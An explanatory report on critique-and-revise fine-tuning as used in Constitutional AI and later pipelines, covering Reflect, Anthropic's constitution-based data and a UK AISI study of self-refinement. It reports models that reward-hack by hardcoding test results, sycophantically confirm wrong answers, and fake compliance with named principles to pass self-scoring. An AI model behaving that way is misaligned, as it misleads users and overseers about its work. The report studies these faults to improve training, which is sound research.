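# Critique-and-revise training: editing a model's own drafts into fine-tuning targets to change its values

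## What it means to edit a model's drafts into training targets

Critique-and-revise training changes how a language model behaves. A model answers a prompt, a critic (a person or a model) writes down what is wrong with the answer, and a second pass rewrites the answer to address the criticism. Developers then fine-tune a model on the original prompts paired with the rewritten answers, which means they continue its training on this comparatively small set of examples. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used the procedure to make an assistant less harmful, and said its main purpose was to alter the distribution of the model's responses.

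Suppose a user sends a business plan for a café and writes, "I am about to put my savings into this. It assumes 400 customers a day from the first week. What do you think?" The model answers, "What a wonderful plan! The location is good and the menu is clear. With your energy it will surely succeed." A critic checks this answer against the principle that the assistant should give an honest assessment even when it is unwelcome, and writes, "The answer praises the plan but skips its weakest point, a sales forecast that few new cafés could meet, although the user is about to risk savings on it." The rewritten answer is, "The location is good and the menu is clear, but few new cafés serve 400 people a day in their first week. I would check whether the business survives on a quarter of that before you commit your savings." The developer stores the user's message with the rewritten answer as the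 training target, and discards the flattering answer and the criticism.

The flattering answer is the draft. The drafter is the model that wrote it, together with any special instructions the model had. The reviser is the model or person that turns the draft into the revision, which is the training target. Kept text is text that appears in both versions, such as the sentence about the location and the menu. The trainee is the model whose weights change. One model can be the drafter, reviser and trainee, but the trainee may also be a model that never saw the drafts before training.

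The developer hopes to change a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including ones unlike the training prompts. A model that becomes frank about café plans but still praises bad poems and unsafe wiring has learned something much narrower.

The prompts in such a pipeline can be very simple. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique prompt names one principle and asks for a rationale and a short list of required changes. The revision prompt includes the critique, the user's request and the original answer, and tells the model to use only the critique and not to refer to the original answer directly. The last instruction matters because a target that began "On reflection, I was too generous" would train the model to apologise for a draft that no user had seen.

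### The targets as a probability distribution

The same prompt can lead to many drafts, each draft to many critiques and each critique to many revisions. Write $x$ for the prompt, $d$ for a draft, $c$ for a critique and $y$ for a revision. The probability that the pipeline produces $y$ as the target for $x$ is then

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{d}\sum_{c} P(d \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, d)\, P(y \mid x, d, c).$$

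The factors belong to the drafter, the critic and the reviser, in that order. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) gives almost the same sum for a pipeline in which people criticised a model's summaries of Reddit posts and the model refined them.

Suppose 80% of drafts contain flattery, the critic flags 90% of those, and the reviser removes the flattery from 95% of the flagged drafts. Unflagged drafts become targets unchanged. Flattery then remains in 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 11.6% of the targets. Most of it is in drafts the critic missed, so a better reviser would help little here.

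A pipeline can also select among its revisions, which changes the distribution again. Scheurer and colleagues sampled five refinements of each summary and kept the one that a model scored highest for incorporating the feedback. In the café case, a filter that rejected four in five of the remaining flattering targets and no others would reduce their share from 11.6% to about 2.6%.

The usual way to train on such targets is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes each target more probable under the trainee. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a target of $T$ tokens, and with $\theta$ standing for the trainee's weights, the loss that training tries to reduce is

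$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens of the target that come before position $t$. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trainee gives to the next token of the target, so an improbable token contributes a large term and a near-certain one almost nothing. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out how rigid this is: at every position the loss treats the observed token as the only right one, even where several others would have served as well. It applies that rule alike to words from the reviser and words left over from the draft.

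For a given prompt, the average loss over many targets is lowest when the trainee's distribution of answers equals $q$. A trainee that fitted the data perfectly would therefore reproduce the pipeline's mistakes at the same rate, 11.6% in the unfiltered case. The loss does not determine how the trainee answers prompts outside the training set.

The two formulas condition $y$ on different inputs. The reviser wrote $y$ from the prompt, the draft and the critique, while the model being trained is given only the prompt. Training therefore teaches the model to give, from the prompt alone, the answer it previously gave only after a critique.

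### Refining an answer and training on the refinement

A model can also critique and revise its drafts while answering, without any training. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the standard early example, prompted a single model to write an answer, give feedback on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, this improved on a single pass by an average of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's preference score on dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but its mathematics score barely changed (92.9 to 93.1). The models mostly failed to notice wrong answers in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of instances. Such feedback gives a model no reason to change its draft, and in a training pipeline the uncorrected error would become a fine-tuning target.

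*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a method that uses extra computation on each answer and needs no fine-tuning. Self-Refine doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user gets an unedited first draft unless the critique-and-revise loop runs again.

Both uses appear in Reflect, a system in which a model answers with a list of principles in its prompt, scores its answer against each principle, and critiques and revises the answer if any score is too low. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this procedure used an average of 3,717 tokens per answer with a demanding set of twelve principles, compared with 742 for the prompted answer alone. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 of the revised answers and tested it with no principles in the prompt. Its average conformity score, judged by a stronger model on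 a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.68 to 4.60. The full Reflect procedure, which uses several times as many tokens, scored 4.65.

Critique accounts for only part of that jump. In Reflect, the model already has the principles in its prompt when it writes the drafts, which scored 4.55 before any critique. Critique and revision added 0.10 to the average, although they also cut the rate of clear violations from 7.7% to 3.5%. Fine-tuning therefore mostly trained the effect of the prompt's instructions into the weights. Some of the principles also require things that are easy to add for show, such as a historical parallel from a non-Western context. Bell and colleagues found that putting their fine-tuned models back into the Reflect loop could make the final answers worse than those of an ordinary model. They suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned to make answers look compliant, even mentioning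 principles by name, and that the self-scoring step then let poor answers pass. If they are right, a model can score 4.60 after a fairly shallow change.

A newer variant trains the model to revise its drafts as it answers. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) fine-tunes a model to write a draft within its reasoning and then decide whether to keep or revise it. The training data contains two revised drafts for every draft kept unchanged. Reinforcement learning then penalises the model when a judge prefers its draft to its revision. This model continues to criticise its drafts after training, whereas the pipelines in the rest of this report aim for a model whose first answer no longer needs criticism.

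### Why developers edit instead of writing afresh

The plainest reason to edit a model's drafts instead of writing answers from scratch is to save money. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), from the developers of a Chinese family of models, calls it unrealistic and uneconomical to expect annotators always to write high-quality answers to tasks that demand expertise or creativity. The developers sometimes had evaluators list the typical defects in a sample of responses, then had a model find those defects and rewrite the answers automatically. People can also do the editing. For *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of machine-written texts with expert corrections, editors were advised to change 20 to 40% of each response. *HelpSteer3* (2025) uses human feedback and human edits to train a model that does the editing.

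Targets made by revising a model's drafts are cheaper than human-written ones and can be just as good. Scheurer and colleagues paid annotators to write both an ideal summary of each post and feedback on the model's attempt. Fine-tuning on the model's refinements matched or beat fine-tuning on the human-written summaries at every dataset size they tried. Summarising posts with GPT-3 is very different from changing a model's values, but the results showed that a sentence or two of criticism can be as useful for training as a newly written answer.

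Drafts also tend to be fluent and complete, so the editor does not have to write from scratch. The prose may still need work, however. The Beemo editors had instructions to improve style, coherence and fluency as well as correct facts.

The third reason is that training on text the model might have written itself disrupts the model less. According to *RAFT* (2026), fine-tuning a model on answers far from how it naturally writes shifts its parameters abruptly and overwrites what it knew before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which forgetting correlated with KL divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A revision that keeps most of a model's own draft should be closer to what the model would write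 on its own than an essay by someone else.

Revisions may be less close to what the model would write on its own than this reasoning suggests. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) warns that rewritten data may look natural to a model only under the rewriting prompt and remain improbable when the model sees the bare question. Every revision runs that risk because its author had a draft and a critique to work from. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT on data sampled only from the starting model did not reduce forgetting enough, while drawing fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. A developer who edits one large batch of drafts and trains on it for several passes may therefore not get the full protection against forgetting.

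Keeping the targets close to the model's own drafts may also make its values harder to change. The research on forgetting covers abilities that developers want to keep, but it is natural to infer that whatever protects a model's knowledge of chemistry also protects its habit of flattery, because a measure of distance between distributions does not distinguish between them. In line with this, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that correct but generic responses from the model itself changed its behaviour only a little. Similar wording can still allow a large change in conduct, as in the revised café answer, which keeps a whole sentence of the draft but reverses its advice.

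### Present use

Anthropic, which introduced Constitutional AI, still builds training data from written principles. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from its model Claude. According to the accompanying post, Anthropic draws on the document at various stages of training, and Claude itself uses it to construct synthetic training data, including responses in line with the document's values and rankings of possible responses. The post does not describe a critique step, but Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Claude critiques and revises its own responses against the principles.

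In a May 2026 Anthropic post, Kutasov and colleagues describe how they made one dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude first answers under an instruction that encourages responses in line with the constitution. It then reviews the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. In the published procedure, Claude reviews and rewrites in one step, without storing a separate critique. Anthropic has applied the post's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

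Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) adapted the recipe for small models in *Constitutional adapters*. They had Claude Opus 5 generate about 18,000 documents from the constitution and trained small add-on modules for open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They first rewrite the user's side of the conversation, then generate a new response with the relevant section of the constitution in the prompt. The new response doesn't have to keep any words from the earlier one, and the last factor in the formula for $q$ no longer depends on the draft.

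Most of a pipeline builder's decisions concern the range between light correction and this kind of regeneration. One is how deeply to edit. The café reviser could have only deleted "What a wonderful plan!", or changed the verdict, or started again from the user's interests. Another is how to treat the text that the reviser keeps. The sentence about the location and the menu survived because the critique did not mention it, but a drafter inclined to please wrote it, and nobody checked whether the location is good. Deeper edits leave less of this text but bring the target closer to the reviser's style. The builder then has to ask what happens to the trainee's own style, and whether the trainee has learned the reviser's judgement or only how the reviser writes.

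## The original procedure: the supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI starts from a model that will help with almost anything, including crimes. Anthropic had trained this model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. For this model, people had judged only which answer was more helpful. The resulting model would explain how to rob a shop, but it would also criticise and rewrite that explanation if told to. The supervised stage that Bai and colleagues designed relies on this readiness to follow instructions. A reinforcement learning stage follows, and neither stage uses human labels of harmful answers.

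### From harmful draft to revision

The prompts come from red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. In the paper's running example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model recommends VeryEasyHack, an app that Bai and colleagues made up.

The pipeline then adds a critique request to the conversation, asking the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its last response. The model replies that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. A revision request then tells the model to rewrite the response without any such content. The revision describes the hacking as an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble. It keeps no clause of the draft, and both of its reasons come from the critique. The revision becomes the training target.

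Each principle consists of a critique request and a matching revision request. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles in a way they describe as ad hoc, and many overlap. Most concern harm in general. Others cover gender bias, help with crimes, suitability for young children, or whether the answer sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist might say. A few of the requests are worded as if there is a fault to find, such as one for the strongest argument that the response was harmful in some way.

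A revision has the same format as a draft, so it can go through the procedure again. The pipeline runs four rounds on each prompt and draws a principle at random for each round. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_0$ for the draft, and $i_k$ for the principle drawn in round $k$. The critique $c_k$ and the revision $y_k$ of that round then follow

$$c_k \sim P(c \mid x, y_{k-1}, i_k), \qquad y_k \sim P(y \mid x, y_{k-1}, c_k, i_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 4.$$

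Each round works on the previous revision, so a sentence that survives the first round has a good chance of surviving them all. In one published sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft gives practical tips. The first revision condemns theft and suggests assistance programmes and food banks. The second critique describes that answer as perfect, and the second revision changes only a few words. The third revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the question suggests that a child wrote it. The principle drawn at random for that round was presumably the one about children. In response to the critique, the fourth revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal. The advice about food banks stays almost unchanged through all four revisions.

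### Worked examples in the prompt

The helpful model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the other way round. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by few-shot prompting, or putting worked examples of a task into the prompt. Their examples were five conversations in the same format, each with a critique request, a critique, a revision request and a revision.

Besides fixing the format, the examples show the model how much to change. In two of them the draft is already good. In one, the assistant talks a user out of setting fire to his boss's car, and in the other it politely answers an insult to poor people. Both critiques are favorable, and both revisions repeat the draft word for word. Another draft lists ways to burn down a house for the insurance money and ends with a warning that arson is a serious crime. The revision deletes the methods and keeps the warning.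 The revision of an answer about sexual consent removes the mistaken claim but leaves the last two sentences nearly intact. The fifth example, which is unrelated to harm, is an overconfident answer about the orbit of Mercury. The revision removes a doubtful theorem and hedges the claims questioned in the critique.

A model that copied the pattern of these examples would leave good drafts alone and keep the harmless parts of bad ones. The wifi revision keeps nothing from its draft, a bigger change than in any of the examples. How much the pipeline changes a draft therefore varies with the draft, the principle drawn and what the model learns from the examples.

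The arson revision also opens with an apology for having agreed to help. The apology makes sense there because the assistant had agreed in an earlier turn that the user can still see. If the user had asked only one question, the apology would be misplaced, an error that the revision prompt in *Beyond Preferences* guards against.

### About a million targets

Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the red-team prompts. A pretrained model, which had learned only to continue text, generated another 140,335 from examples. The pipeline produced four revisions for each of these 182,831 prompts, for a total of 731,324 revised answers.

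A model trained only on these might learn to treat every user with suspicion. To preserve helpfulness, Bai and colleagues added 135,296 ordinary requests for help, all written by people. The helpful model answered each one twice, and these 270,592 answers went into the training data without critique or revision. All sampling was at temperature 1, meaning the model picked each word according to its own probabilities, with no extra preference for the most likely ones. Training made a single pass through the data in batches of 1,024 sequences, with a constant learning rate half that of pretraining.

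The full set held 731,324 + 270,592 = 1,001,916 target responses, of which about 27% were unedited drafts. The true share of unedited text was probably higher, because the worked examples teach the reviser to return a good draft unchanged, and some red-team drafts must have been good. Because the training loss is summed over tokens rather than responses, the unedited drafts also had more than 27% of the influence if answers to ordinary requests run longer than refusals.

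The figure also depends on how many revisions of each red-team prompt go into the training set. Bai and colleagues used the revisions from all four rounds. If they had kept only the last one, the same helpfulness data would have made up 270,592 of 453,423 targets, or about 60%. A builder who copies the procedure but keeps only final revisions, without reducing the helpfulness data, will therefore train mostly on unedited text.

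Using every round also has drawbacks. For red-team prompts, the targets are drawn equally from the four rounds, so the least revised answers count as much as the most revised. Suppose harmful advice remained in 10% of first revisions, 6% of second, 5% of third and 4% of fourth. The targets would then contain it 6.25% of the time, compared with 4% if only the last revision were used. The rounds also repeat one another, as the food banks did, so four revisions of one prompt teach the model less than revisions of four different prompts would.

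### The trainee was not the drafter

In the methods section, Bai and colleagues describe fine-tuning a pretrained model on the revisions from every round. This is their most detailed description and the best guide to what they did. They also describe training a pretrained model in their account of the data and training settings and in the introduction, though in the introduction they mention only the final revisions. The abstract is easy to misread because they write that they "finetune the original model on revised responses", and a reader would naturally take the original model to be the helpful one that wrote the drafts.

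Later accounts tend to simplify the procedure. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines each training example as the prompt with the final completion. Anthropic has summarised the first phase as the model learning to critique and revise its own responses, but the critiques were never training targets. Replications on small open models, such as *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) with Llama 3-8B, also fine-tune on the final revisions.

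Which model was fine-tuned matters to anyone who wants to change a model's values. The helpful model had learned through RLHF a strong tendency to do what users ask. Bai and colleagues instead fine-tuned the pretrained model, which had never had that training, on the revised answers. This produced a new assistant that complied less with harmful requests, but it did not require removing the tendency from a model that already had it. A developer whose finished assistant flatters its users does need to remove an existing tendency. Fine-tuning on revised answers might work as well there, or the existing tendency might make it less effective. Bai and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the helpful model on its own revisions, so their results leave this open.

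The difference also weakens one of the usual reasons for editing a model's own drafts, which is that a model trained on its own text should forget less. Here the text came from a different model, though a closely related one, since Anthropic's RLHF models for this work started directly from pretrained ones. The trainee could pick up the helpful model's habits only from the text that model wrote, including the 270,592 answers that were never critiqued.

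### How the revisions scored

Bai and colleagues measured the revisions themselves, before any fine-tuning, with preference models. A preference model is a language model trained on people's comparisons of answers to give any answer a numerical score. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}.$$

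A lead of one point therefore predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from Anthropic, also gives the conversion to Elo, the rating scale used in chess. One preference-model point equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

On red-team prompts, the harmlessness score rose with each revision from the first to the fourth, as did the score from a preference model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness. The score for helpfulness alone fell. Some drop is expected, because a reply that withholds requested hacking advice, for example, is less helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked.

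When Bai and colleagues read the samples, however, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while later ones made only minor improvements that were harder to see. They also warned that preference scores become less reliable at higher values and that readers should treat the steady rise in scores with caution.

That warning rests on an earlier paper by the same group, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In one experiment, the group split its comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. It then trained assistants to score well on the first model and checked their answers with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. The group attributed the unreliability of high scores to a lack of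 data about very good answers. This shortage was worse for harmlessness because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like.

The Constitutional AI revisions didn't come from training against a preference model, so they weren't shaped by its weaknesses as those assistants were, but the shortage of data still applies. A revision that politely declines to help with hacking already scores near the top of the range, where the preference model had few training examples for ranking one good refusal above another. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found in newer experiments that the preference score tracked a separate judge model's verdicts up to about 0.8, and tracked them less closely above that.

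A bias toward evasive answers may also have raised the scores. Bai and colleagues suspect that the combined preference model learned to reward such answers from their older comparison data, because crowdworkers at the time had simply chosen whichever response was less harmful. If the harmlessness model had the same bias, later revisions could have scored higher by saying less. However, when Bai and colleagues read the revisions, they found that they were rarely evasive. Both the scores and this reading therefore support the improvement from the first revision, but the case for a third or fourth rests almost entirely on scores in the range where they are least reliable.

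The number of principles made little difference to the harmlessness score. Bai and colleagues expected a larger set to make the revisions more varied, which would help the reinforcement learning that followed, but they did not measure this variety. All 16 principles were about harm and many were nearly the same, so the comparison varied the number of principles more than the values they expressed. It therefore does not show that the content of a constitution is unimportant.

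### Whether the critique was necessary

Bai and colleagues also had the model revise its draft directly, without a critique. For small models, revisions that followed a critique scored higher for harmlessness. For large models, the critique gave at most a very slight advantage, and the paper describes the difference as not noticeable.

In samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), some critiques were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts, most likely because the revision request was enough by itself. The request already includes an instruction to remove harmful content, and a large model doesn't need an accurate critique to identify what is wrong with advice on breaking into a neighbour's wifi. If so, $y_k$ in the revision formula depends mostly on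 the draft and the principle, and only weakly on the critique.

Direct revision is easier when the harm is blatant. The café answer had a subtler flaw, in that it failed to mention the sales forecast. An instruction to make the answer more honest might only make its tone more sober, whereas a critique that points out the forecast gives the reviser a specific problem to fix. This is an inference, since Bai and colleagues compared the two methods only by their harmlessness scores. They kept the critiques because these might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help uncover subtler harms. Anthropic's 2026 pipeline has no separate critique.

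### The fine-tuned model

Bai and colleagues call the model trained on the revisions and the unedited helpful answers SL-CAI, short for supervised learning and Constitutional AI. To evaluate it, crowdworkers wrote their own side of a conversation and, at each turn, chose between replies from two models. The researchers summarized these choices as Elo ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons across 24 model versions.

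SL-CAI was less harmful than a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone, but more harmful than one trained with RLHF using human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either of them, though it was more helpful and less harmful than the pretrained model.

Bai and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. They suspect that this instruction lowered the harmlessness rating of the model trained on both kinds of feedback, which often gave stock refusals, and raised that of the purely helpful model. These two models, between which SL-CAI fell, were therefore closer together on harmlessness than in the group's earlier work.

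The crowdworkers' test conversations were new, but they resembled those used to train the preference models and the reinforcement-learning models. A good rating therefore shows that the model behaves better when people bait it in the usual ways, but not that its disposition has changed. Bai and colleagues expected that their methods could also change a model's tone, writing style or personality, but they did not test that here.

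### A first step towards reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues intended the supervised stage simply as preparation for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens the answers that score well, so a model has to produce a good kind of answer before training can reward it. If a model always explains how to hack the wifi, there are no refusals to reinforce. Fine-tuning on revisions makes thoughtful refusals common from the start, which, according to the paper, reduces "the need for exploration and the total length of training" in the second stage.

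In that second stage, SL-CAI generated pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and another model compared them against a principle. SL-CAI was also the starting point for the reinforcement learning. The final models were significantly more harmless than both SL-CAI and the RLHF models. Lambert observes that Constitutional AI is known mainly for the AI-generated preferences used in this second stage.

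The second stage can also work without the first. To compare sets of principles more cleanly, Kundu and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning on revisions and started from a 175-billion-parameter helpful model after 250 steps of RLHF. One run from this model rewarded answers that were good for humanity as well as helpful, and the model became both more helpful and more harmless during training. They did not run a matching experiment with the supervised stage, so it remains unclear how much time or quality the revisions would have added. Their model was also much larger, and may have been able to find good answers without that preparation.

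### Edit depth in these experiments

None of these experiments tests edit depth separately. The number of rounds is not a reliable measure of depth, because the grocery answers changed almost completely in the first round and by only a few phrases in each of the next three. Each round also drew a new principle, so a fourth revision could differ from a third because its principle was about children, not because the edit was deeper. The comparison between critiqued and direct revisions changed the information available to the reviser but did not control how much it rewrote.

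Bai and colleagues trained separate models on the revisions up to the first, second, third and fourth rounds, but did not report how they compared. Even a comparison could not easily have separated the effect of more revision from differences in the training data. If the helpfulness data was held constant, about 60% of the targets would have been unedited for the model trained only on first revisions, compared with about 27% for the model trained on all four rounds. The model trained on first revisions would also have had a quarter as many red-team targets. A cleaner test would give two revisers the same drafts and critiques, tell one to change as little as possible and the other to start again, and train a copy of the same model on each reviser's work, using equal numbers of revisions.

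## Choosing the editor: the model itself, a stronger model or a person

In Constitutional AI, the helpful model criticised and rewrote its own drafts. A developer can also give the drafts to a stronger model or to a person. The choice affects which faults get corrected, what each target costs and what else enters the training data along with the corrections. Researchers have seldom compared these editors on the same drafts, and even more rarely when the goal was to change a model's values, so much of the evidence for each comes from experiments on summaries, arithmetic or word counts.

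### Faults that an editor never notices

Suppose some of a model's drafts contain flattery, and each pass of an editor removes it from 60% of the drafts that still have it. If the passes succeed or fail independently of one another, 40% of the flattering drafts remain after one pass and 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, after four. Now suppose the editor never recognises 20% of the cases as flattery, perhaps because they praise the user's courage and not the plan. It still fixes 60% of the others on each pass. With $s$ for the share it never notices and $p$ for its success rate on the rest, the share left after $n$ passes is

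$$r_n = s + (1 - s)(1 - p)^n.$$

Four passes then leave 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0256, or 22%, and no number of passes can bring the figure below 20%.

A single pass does not reveal the blind spot, because this editor fixes 48% of the flattering drafts the first time and a slightly weaker editor with no blind spot would do the same. On later passes, the weaker editor would keep fixing 48% of the remaining cases, while this editor fixes 37% on the second pass, 23% on the third and 12% on the fourth. A developer can see this decline by having someone other than the editor count the remaining cases after each pass.

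A different editor can help where more passes by the same editor cannot. Suppose two editors each always miss 20% of cases, independently of each other, and fix 60% of the rest per pass. Two passes by each leave 10.8% of the flattery, about half the 22% that four passes by one of them would leave. If both miss the same cases, using both also leaves 22%. A second model from the same family, trained on much the same data, may therefore add little.

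A model's critique is likely to share the faults of its draft because the same weights produce both. If training has taught the model that good advice begins with warm praise, it will write the praise and then find nothing wrong with it.

Where the text appears in the conversation also matters. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The blind spot was then

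$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, so the models corrected an error in their own reply only about a third as often as the same error in a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could often correct the error but did not do so unprompted. Tsui attributes the problem to fine-tuning data in which answers almost never include a correction. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

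These results suggest a simple precaution for self-editing: show the model its draft in a new conversation as someone else's work. The benefit may be small, because most of the errors in these tests were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The tests cover mathematics, logic and facts, so they do not measure how well a model recognises flattery, in its own answers or in anyone else's.

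### Misaligned models that refine their own answers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested self-editing on models deliberately given behavioral faults. The researchers had the models refine their own answers, then trained them on the refined answers. Self-refinement was one of seven methods they compared, all of which train a model to agree with itself in some way.

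They produced four kinds of faulty model:

- Reward-hacking models had learned to score well without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected test results.
- Models with emergent misalignment had trained on risky financial advice and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions as well.
- Models with a spurious correlation had learned to treat any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a sign of a good rating.
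- Sycophantic models had trained on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. They went on to confirm wrong answers too.

Africa and Mani started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS families. They ran each combination five times on each of the five smaller models and once on each of the two largest, producing 108 faulty models.

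Each faulty model wrote a draft for prompts it had not trained on. It then got the draft back with the instruction "Please carefully review the draft answer above and provide an improved, final version." The refined answer became the training target. As a control, Africa and Mani trained four of the smaller models on their unrefined first answers. The table gives the average results for models of up to 20 billion parameters, with changes in percentage points.

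| Fault | Average rate before | Change after self-refinement | Change after training on plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −11.6 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +7.8 | −0.7 |

Training on refined answers reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made the models more sycophantic. Training on plain answers achieved more than half of the reduction in reward hacking, so much of that reduction did not depend on refinement. Plain answers barely changed sycophancy on average, which suggests that refinement caused the increase.

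Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable a fault is. They compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts, and found that the answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Reward hacking took many forms, whereas sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. If a model cheats in a different way each time, it may well drop the trick on a second attempt. A model that always praises the user will probably keep the praise when asked for a better answer, and may phrase it more persuasively.

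The average increase in sycophancy is uncertain. Its standard deviation across runs was 16.8 points, more than twice the average. When Africa and Mani compared refinement with plain answers on matching runs, the difference in sycophancy was not statistically significant (p > 0.17). None of the results for self-refinement remained significant after correction for the study's 28 comparisons. Sampling also differed between the two conditions, since the models always chose the most probable next token for plain answers but wrote refined answers with some randomness. The evidence that sycophancy increases is much stronger across all seven methods together, where only 43 of 174 runs reduced it.

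The paper also gives two slightly different sets of figures for self-refinement. In the first, which uses about 25 runs per fault, reward hacking fell by 11.6 points on average and in 20 of 25 runs (80%). In the second, which uses 27 runs per fault, it fell by 9.9 points on average and in 20 runs (74%). Emergent misalignment fell in 19 of 25 runs in the first set and 21 of 27 in the second. These counts are what one would get if the second set added one run from each of the two 70-billion-parameter models, and both models got worse on reward hacking but improved on emergent misalignment. The 70-billion-parameter models did show this pattern when averaged over the five methods that, like self-refinement, generate new training answers, with reward hacking rising by 23.0 points and emergent misalignment falling by 22.2. Self-editing may therefore not reduce reward hacking in large models.

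The type of starting model mattered even more for sycophancy. The rate rose by 19.8 points among models built from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 0.2 points among those built from the instruction-tuned version, which had also been trained to behave as an assistant. These figures are again averages over the five methods, and Africa and Mani do not report self-refinement separately. Developers who edit a finished assistant's drafts are closer to the instruction-tuned case, so the average of 7.8 points may overstate their risk, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

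Africa and Mani's refinement prompt is only a request for an improved answer. It does not name a principle or suggest that anything might be wrong, so the model has to rely on its own standard for a good answer, which in a sycophantic model includes agreeing with the user. The revision requests in Constitutional AI specify what to remove. A request to correct any mistake in the user's arithmetic might well have reduced sycophancy, but Africa and Mani did not try one. Their results are therefore evidence against simply asking a model to do better, but they do not show how well self-editing works with an explicit principle.

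### Fixing a fault after finding it

An editor has to notice a flaw and then fix it, and models can fail at either step. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained small Llama models to correct factual errors in summaries. One model, the critic, examined each sentence and either described an error or wrote "no error". Another rewrote the summary with as few changes as possible. Half of the critic's training sentences were correct, so that it would learn to leave good text alone.

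The critic learned to write "no error" almost every time, including for 99% of the sentences in which people had found an error. The resulting summaries scored higher than the drafts in 1% of cases and the same in 97%. About 57% of the drafts were already correct, so the system fixed almost none of the faulty ones. "No error" was an easy shortcut to learn because it was the right answer for half the training examples and was always worded the same way.

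Results improved when Wadhwa and colleagues used a separate model to find errors, which only judged whether a sentence agreed with the source document. They then trained the critic and the reviser on faulty text alone. The critic described the same error as the human annotators in 58% of the faulty sentences, and 17% of the summaries improved. The small models could act on specific criticism. In a check of 50 summaries, the trained Llama 3 8B reviser made 96% of the suggested corrections, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 69% for the older Llama 2 7B.

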